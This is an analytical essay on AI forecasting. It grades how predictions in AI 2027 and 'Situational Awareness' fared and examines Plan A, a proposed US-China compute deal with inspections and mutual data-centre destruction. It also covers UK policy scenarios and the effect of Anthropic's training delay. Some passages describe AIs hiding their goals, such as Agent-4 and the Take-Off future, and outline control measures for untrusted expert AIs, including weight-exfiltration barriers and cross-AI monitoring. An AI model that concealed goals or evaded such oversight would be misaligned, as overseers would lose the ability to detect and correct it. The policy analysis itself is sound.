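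The essay was wrong about chips and politics. New chip factories took longer to build than Kokotajlo expected, and the shortage got worse instead of easing. The internet didn't split into separate ideological territories, and propaganda written by AI didn't transform public debate. Kokotajlo thinks he predicted the split by extending a trend from 2021, when technology companies seemed to favour the left in moderating what people posted. Several of them later stopped or switched sides. He remains unsure about propaganda, because anyone who runs a successful campaign of fake accounts has good reason to hide it.

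Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in both of Kokotajlo's scenarios mostly held up, while many of the political and cultural ones failed. Nardo argues that forecasters could predict capabilities by extending lines on a graph, but that no such graph exists for how voters will react to job losses or whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate. The table above partly supports this. The story was wrong about Beijing merging its companies and about the public. It was closer on Washington, although officials there acted sooner and differently than it predicted.

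This pattern matters more for the later chapters of *AI 2027* than for the earlier ones. Most of the plot is about technology until the end of 2026, after which it increasingly depends on decisions by a president, a general secretary and a committee that votes 6–4.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He based this on growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, each of which was increasing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly 3.2 times, a year. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year and 10,000-fold in four years.

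Aschenbrenner expected automated research to cause an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. He thought the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also thought secrecy would become vital, because whoever had the algorithms and weights would have the advantage.

Graders agree that his trend forecasts held up well. Compute grew and algorithms improved at roughly the rates he predicted, and spending on data centres exceeded his forecast. A scorecard written two years after the essay rated three of its eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

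The scorecard marks one prediction wrong, that open models would fade as companies locked up their secrets. Chinese developers instead kept releasing open models a few months behind the best American ones. The best models have remained private, so a defender could argue that the prediction holds on a narrower reading. The scorecard uses the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policies depend on it, and promises to reopen the verdict if the gap grows beyond 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

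Assessments of a forecast can become outdated within months. In March 2026, Jamie Harris's evaluation, *How did Leopold do*, called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best available figure was $60 billion. But Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction was therefore almost exactly right for the two companies combined, though still wrong for the largest company alone.

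Graders can't yet judge the main predictions in either essay. People read "Situational Awareness" for its predictions of an intelligence explosion and a government project, and neither was due by 2026.

### How other forecasters did

A score of 75 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how well other forecasters did. Todd found that almost everyone except the heads of AI companies expected slower progress than actually occurred over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected the advances they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

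| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
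| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

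Todd identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. Many people, Todd included, thought the faster progress since 2024 might revert to the old trend, so they predicted a rate between the two. They also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2 to 4 percent can be as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so a test can seem out of reach shortly before models master it.

Forecasts for 2025 alone had been less one-sided. Respondents in that year's survey overestimated SWE-bench scores but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argued that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much in response to disappointing benchmark results. People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about when AI will match humans, as Lifland and the start-up Mechanize do, because they differ on what a high score proves.

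In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra set more practical tests, choosing two tasks in each of five areas. In each area, Cotra gave AI about an 80 percent chance of completing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of completing the other. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), reports that by mid-August AI had clearly completed two of the ten tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple visual novel.

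It was ambiguous whether AI could produce a publishable mathematics paper, since it had proved new results but might not be able to write them up. It was also unclear whether AI had organised a child's birthday party. Claude Fable's answer was that someone had probably used AI to do this without reporting it, but OpenAI's Sol disagreed, and Cotra sided with Sol. Nobody had let an AI organise a wedding.

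Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. This conclusion depends partly on judging how easily AI managed each task, because the count of successes alone can't establish it. The original probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. Counting only clear successes gives two, which is slower than expected, while including every doubtful case gives five, which is much faster.

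*AI 2027* did well compared with other forecasts, and Todd considers it one of the most accurate of the period. It predicted faster progress than occurred on many measures, while most others predicted slower progress. Its revenue errors were smaller than the others' in 2025 and in the same direction as everyone else's in 2026.

### What a good record is worth

Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. When the authors graded their own scenario, they marked a long passage about how companies train models as already true at publication. *Checking in on AI-2027* warned that the predictions for mid-2025 were the easiest to verify. Extending trends for a few months should produce good results, and a forecaster deserves credit mainly for claims that others would have got wrong. By that standard, the revenue forecast deserves more credit than the burrito prediction.

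The AI Futures Project also graded itself. It chose the claims, the rules and the weights, and later decided which predictions to drop. In its favour, it published every score in a spreadsheet, reported the averages it considered worse, and graded itself harshly on AI's contribution to research. The outside checks gave broadly similar results, but they may also be biased, because people who spend a year tracking a scenario are usually impressed by it.

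People remember the scenarios that look accurate in hindsight, so a famous forecast may owe its reputation to luck even when the grading is fair. If 20 people write scenarios, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking remarkably accurate five years later through luck alone, the chance that at least one of them does is 64 percent.

How much such a success should impress anyone depends on how common skill is. Suppose one forecaster in ten is skilled and has a 30 percent chance of writing a scenario that good, while the others have a 5 percent chance. After one success, the probability that the forecaster is skilled is

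(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40 percent.

A second success of the same kind raises the probability to 80 percent. *AI 2027* is better evidence of Kokotajlo's skill than "What 2026 Looks Like", although the earlier essay looked further ahead. This is because readers discovered the 2021 essay after much of it had come true, but were already following his forecasts when *AI 2027* came out in 2025.

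A forecast that is accurate about 2026 may still be wrong about later years. A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it leaps from good benchmark scores to doing most office work. The reader saw nothing in the first story that implied the second. Its authors had similarly warned that their forecast became much less reliable after 2026.

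Evidence favours one view over another only if the two views predict different things. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who expects decades of gradual change could both have predicted that AI companies would earn a great deal in 2026, so high revenue doesn't help much in deciding between them. The blog Second Thoughts originally said that the two views do not diverge until AI matches people at almost everything. Lifland replied that there would be earlier signs, though people would have to look for them carefully, and the blog changed its wording to say that the views do not diverge *much* until then.

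The speed of AI research is the best candidate for such a sign. The feedback loop in *AI 2027* becomes more likely if AI contributes a steadily growing amount to research, while the gradual view becomes more likely if that contribution stalls because experiments or judgement hold it back. METR's estimate for Anthropic therefore supports the later part of the scenario more than accurate revenue figures do. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

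But METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and most of the measured progress was on tasks with clear answers. It also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, so there is less than a year of data on the loop. Even a much longer record of revenue and research speed would test only the technical part of the scenario, not whether an AI like Agent-4 would hide its goals or whether officials would vote to keep using it.

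## Testing plans against scenarios

Planners can test a policy by writing one detailed story in which it has to succeed, or by running it through many different futures and looking for those in which it fails. A single story shows whether the parts of a plan fit together, for example whether a treaty takes effect before anyone knows how to inspect a data centre. By comparing many futures, planners can see whether the plan depends on one guess about how AI will develop, since a treaty that works in its author's story can still be useless if China takes the lead.

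### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project calls the single-story test "scenario scrutiny". Someone proposing a policy for advanced AI tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is pursuing its own interests. The group thinks many proposals fail this test.

Some plans turn out to have little content. A writer who puts "democratic, multinational development of AGI" into a scenario has to decide which countries vote and who controls the chips. If the person proposing it doesn't know, the group calls the phrase an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes.

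The goal of "beating China" doesn't help the United States decide what to do after it wins the race. The group quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the country would do if it built AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese AI projects, seek approval for air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy rapid growth until Chinese AGI arrived. These choices lead to very different worlds.

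Liability law would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, a liability law from 2026 might have prevented some risky public releases. The main problem in the scenario, however, is that OpenBrain has to choose between keeping Agent-4, which may be unsafe, and giving up its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on that choice.

The group concedes that liability could work well against human misuse of AI, because the courts would still exist afterwards to make the company pay. It suggests a different test for policies like this one that aren't meant to solve everything. The writer looks for a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asks how much they had to distort the most likely scenario to produce it.

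While drafting its next scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It then realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

The group acknowledges that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and busy officials need the list as well. Readers may argue over minor details. Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring on one scenario, since even a best guess about the future may be unlikely.

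A plausible success story is also only a minimum requirement for a plan. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should ask for but which isn't enough to win the contract. The test is weakest when the person who wants the plan to succeed also decides what everyone in the story does. Tabletop exercises reduce this problem by giving those decisions to other people.

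### Plan A: a deal in 2029

In *AI 2040* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project tested its own proposal, Plan A. The group recommends that governments adopt the plan but doesn't predict that they will. It does intend the events that follow adoption as predictions. According to the group's announcement, superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this story, but would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

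In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that it assumes American leaders make only good decisions while every other country follows its own interests, including by trying to cheat. In the scenario, several frightening demonstrations of AI have convinced Washington by the late 2020s that it is losing control. The US can't slow down alone without letting China catch up, so the President proposes joint rules. China accepts because it shares some of these fears and, since it is losing the race, finds an enforced tie attractive.

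Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments first take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that each chip goes to a licensed buyer. They then trace existing chips through sales records. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the authors expect inspectors to find 98.5 percent of the total. The chips move to licensed sites where each country can monitor what the other is doing.

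Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop, so work on it would have to begin by about 2027 or 2028. In an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the cost of the first equipment at less than $10 billion. Monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

Plan A also requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train models and what they do in their research clusters. Customers' conversations would fall under separate rules. Kokotajlo says open research would help safety researchers learn from one another, show outsiders which values a company was training into its AIs, and let rivals catch up. By the end, dozens of companies are at the frontier, so no small group controls the only powerful AIs.

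Delay is also dangerous, because if the deal collapsed after several years, the world would have perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute as when the deal began, and a new race would go even faster. Plan A therefore includes a provision called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country can destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own in return. If the agreement breaks down, the data centres built under it are destroyed, which returns both countries to roughly where they started.

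### From 2029 to 2040

Under the deal, companies continue to train better models at the monitored sites in the early 2030s, below a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop at AIs that match the best human experts. Researchers then use huge numbers of these AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

The plan doesn't assume that the expert-level AIs are trustworthy. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people investigate anything suspicious. The authors accept that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence. Around 2040, when researchers are very confident that they have solved the alignment problem, governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence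 follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is for the sake of the story and the AIs should wait until 2100 if necessary.

Even at this slower pace, output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. A citizens' dividend supports everyone else. Such fast growth could restart the arms race by itself. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). The countries therefore cap growth at one doubling a year and confine the fastest growth to zones that all of them can inspect.

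Alexander calls the middle of the story a "pleasant fantasy". Its economic figures depend on a long series of assumptions about robots, politics and prices, but the estimate of how many chips inspectors could find depends on existing sales records and buildings.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives. One of these, Plan S, is a stricter international deal that stops AI from becoming more capable. The authors are most sympathetic to a version in which the halt lasts at least three to five years and progress then resumes more slowly than in Plan A.

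Plan B applies if negotiations with China fail. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the United States then develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

Plans C and D involve less government action. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, used the same letters in an earlier scheme. In his Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of several months to work on safety, without much government help. In his Plan D, the company doesn't take the danger seriously enough, and at most a few dozen employees do what they can. The Japanese company Timewell reports that *AI 2040* rates Plan D the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent.

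### What testing changed

The problem of verification affected the authors' priorities as well as their plot, and they now want governments to invest in inspection technology before any deal exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) independently supports this, arguing that early investment can make later agreements politically possible. Harack is less hopeful about rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. That could be a serious problem for Plan A, in which robots eventually do much of the work.

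In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before any serious American regulation. Within weeks of its publication, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggested that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to join. Chinese companies learn from American models by distilling or stealing them, so slower progress in America would also slow China.

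One of the August proposals would require companies to use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. Another would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The group thought the government would ideally set a maximum level of risk and independent assessors would estimate whether each company stayed below it, though this would be hard to run well.

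To illustrate that system, the group imagined an 18-month takeoff in which the chance of an AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under US rules that still keep the country ahead of China. If three companies each add a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The numbers are invented, but they show why the group still wants an international deal. By December, Lifland and his colleagues thought that limits on research compute were more promising for now than rules based on judgements of safety.

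### Where the authors expect the deal to fail

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent, but for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. He compares this to Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse.

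According to Friedman, the authors also estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year, and the deal has a 49 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. The most important is that treaties break down. The Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before tensions over Ukraine ended them.

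The second reason is the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss. At the growth rates in *AI 2027*'s compute forecast, China would have about 27 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so it could hide around 400,000 of them. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei campus at Horinger. The authors calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. A deal that runs from 2029 to 2040 leaves little room for error in that calculation.

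The third reason is that better chips and algorithms could one day let a university's computers train a dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to search far more than a few giant data centres.

### Objections to Plan A

Friedman's main objection is that a stress test can't assume the political change on which the plan depends. That objection is right about the chance of adoption, which the story doesn't test. But the story can still test whether a deal would survive once governments wanted one, and this test revealed that the verification technology was missing.

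The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators approve of the method, but American regulators want to ban it. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually gives in. The essay asks why either country would let a rival destroy its data centres without first agreeing on how to settle such disputes.

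One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited the critic to propose something better. This reply answers the claim that the plan would make the world worse, but it doesn't explain why leaders would sign. Clear rules are also more important here than in an ordinary treaty because of the threat to each country's economy.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a weakness. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other has radar. There is no equivalent signal that an AI is about to escape control, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. A country that depended less on AI than its rival could gain by starting the mutual destruction for unrelated reasons.

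*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would want the deal. The United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its leaders may not think they are losing. The author who replied accepted that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but said it would strengthen America's.

Privacy is a further objection. Inspectors would have physical access to the data centres that run almost all AI, and AI would by then be involved in nearly everything people do. The plan allows 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that are guaranteed not to keep customers' data, and up to 100 billion for services without that guarantee. In reply, the author said Plan A would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of computing power had the privacy guarantee and if the plan didn't ban new open models.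 If so, it would be better to remove those restrictions than to reject the whole plan because of them.

A reader of the announcement pointed out that the scenario omits an important possibility. If voters feared AI companies as much as they do in the scenario, the US government might take the companies over. American officials do something close to this in *AI 2027*, so Plan A needs to explain why they don't here.

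thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that many of the objections are mirror images of one another and takes this as a good sign. It is weak evidence, because a plan can be both too slow for one critic and too fast for another and still fail for a third reason, such as the lack of a way to settle disputes.

### How British officials should use the scenarios

The guidance for the UK government's scenarios covers testing a plan against several futures. GO-Science wants departments to use its five scenarios as a common starting point and add details for their own work. A transport department, for instance, would have to work out what the Slow Burn or Take-Off scenario would mean for drivers and freight.

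Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes six steps for departments. Officials ask how they would meet their objectives in each future and what they could measure to tell which one was approaching. They test their plan against every scenario and note any changes that would help in several of them. They also decide which future would be best for their objective, consider how people in other countries would view that future, and check whether their proposal makes a bad future more likely.

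The guidance also recommends backcasting. A team chooses a future it wants and works backwards from 2030 to find the steps that would lead there, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. *AI 2027* used the opposite method, working forwards to avoid forcing events towards an ending. Backcasting suits planning better than forecasting, because a planner is supposed to have an ending in mind. The team can then use scenario scrutiny to check whether other countries would take the steps the plan requires of them.

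### Chip export controls in five futures

The table below applies the third of these steps to an American policy. Suppose the United States keeps strict controls on the sale and rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies, with the aim of keeping China's best models well behind its own. **This is an illustration. The verdicts are not GO-Science's.**

| Future | What matters for the policy | Does it still work? | Possible change |
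|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Price, energy and factories decide the competition | Partly: China competes well with weaker chips | Allow sales of older chips |
| Open Frontier | Chinese open models spread worldwide, and conflict disrupts chip supplies | Poorly: anyone can download models that nearly match the best | Spend more on defending against misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Allies agree on safety standards but can't confirm compliance | Yes, for now | Offer chips in return for inspections |
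| Transformation Economy | Two American companies dominate | Yes, but other countries resent their dependence | Guarantee supplies to allies |
| Take-Off | China is close behind and America's leading AI has hidden goals | Poorly: the remaining lead doesn't make that AI safe | Use the lead to slow down, or trade it for a deal |

Better tracking of chips would help in all five futures, so a government could start on it before knowing which one was coming. It would make export controls harder to evade and help inspectors check compliance with an agreement. Kokotajlo supports chip tracking as an early measure, along with either enforcing export controls properly or repealing them.

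GO-Science left new British policies out of its futures, but each future contains assumptions about what the United States has done. China's position in Take-Off, for example, partly reflects whatever export controls the United States had by then. The futures are therefore better for testing British policy than American policy. A more careful test of the export controls would start with futures rewritten without them.

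### Robust decision making

A set of five futures can easily omit the combination of events that would make a plan fail. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a way to test plans against many more. In this method, which RAND calls robust decision making, analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. They then look for the conditions that the failures have in common and change the plan to deal with them. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in many futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

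A small example with export controls shows how this works. Suppose the policy succeeds if China's largest AI project stays at least nine months behind an American leader with 20 percent of the world's compute. Two things are uncertain: China's share of world compute, and how much of that share Beijing puts into one project. Using the growth rate from *AI 2027*'s compute forecast, 3.4 times a year, China's lag in months is 12 × ln(20 ÷ *x*) ÷ ln 3.4, where *x* is its largest project's percentage of world compute:

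| China's share of world compute | 30% of it in one project | 60% in one project | 90% in one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| 8% | 21 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 12% | 17 months | 10 months | **6 months** |
| 16% | 14 months | **7 months** | **3 months** |

The policy fails in three of the 12 futures, shown in bold. In all three, China has at least 12 percent of the world's compute and has put most of it into one project. Officials could watch for a merger of Chinese AI companies and prepare a response in case it happens.

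If China copies every new algorithm immediately, and algorithms matter as much as compute, the lags are half as long and the policy fails in nine of the 12 futures. It succeeds only if China has 8 percent or less and spreads it among several projects, or has 4 percent and puts no more than 60 percent of it into any one project. Export controls therefore depend on good security to work, which a planner who considered only chips would miss.

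Counting both versions, the policy fails in 12 of 24 futures, though these aren't equally likely. Analysts can leave probabilities until the end, then ask how likely the bad combinations must be for another policy to be better, as in the earlier example of a safeguard against Take-Off.

The method needs a reasonable model of how a policy leads to results. RAND has often used the method for water planning, where engineers know roughly how a drought affects a reservoir. Forecasters disagree much more about how a loss of compute affects AI research, and thousands of simulations using the wrong model would all contain the same mistake.

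### A six-week delay at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project has used its model to test a real decision, Anthropic's postponement of its next large training run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, disclosed the delay on November 30, 2026, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) includes his explanation. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

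Lifland reported the next day that, according to the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. During the six-week delay, its staff and existing models can keep running experiments and improving algorithms. The run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned, so the model should be better than the one Anthropic would have begun in November. The main loss is that researchers wait longer for the new model's help. Losing 2 or 3 days out of 42 means progress continues at about 93 to 95 percent of its usual speed.

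Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to rivals, even if dangerous AI arrives only days later. The estimate also leaves out what the delay achieves. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft, which would matter a great deal even if it barely changed the date of a milestone.

Measures that continually affect research have a larger effect in the group's model. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable AI. The group estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In the group's model, such a rule would delay the first milestone by about two months and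 the second by three and a half to five months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model. The second delay is longer because the waits add up over several generations of AI models.

These estimates compare two runs of the same model, one with the policy and one without, so an error in the expected date of superintelligence matters less than it would in a forecast. But they depend directly on how much each new AI model speeds up research, which remains very uncertain. Postponing one training run does much less than limiting the models or compute that a company uses for research, and this broad comparison is more reliable than the exact number of days.

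### Have these tests changed any decisions?

There is little public evidence that testing against scenarios has led departments to abandon or rewrite policies. GO-Science does say that departments, including the health department, have widely used its first set of scenarios to test policies and still ask for it regularly, which shows that officials find the scenarios useful.

The AI Futures Project has attracted attention. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and according to the group's website, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Neither event shows that a politician changed a decision.

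Some later proposals resemble the group's. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, came out in July 2026, weeks after Plan A. It said the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November also resembles an idea the group had already written about. But many people were working on these problems, and the similarities don't show where the signatories or Amodei got their ideas.

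The AI Futures Project made the clearest documented change when it added an early programme for verification to its own plan. That is a benefit, though authors can revise their own proposal more easily than a government can revise a policy that already has a budget and supporters. A government department could provide much better evidence by publishing a plan before and after testing it against the five futures, with the reasons for each change.
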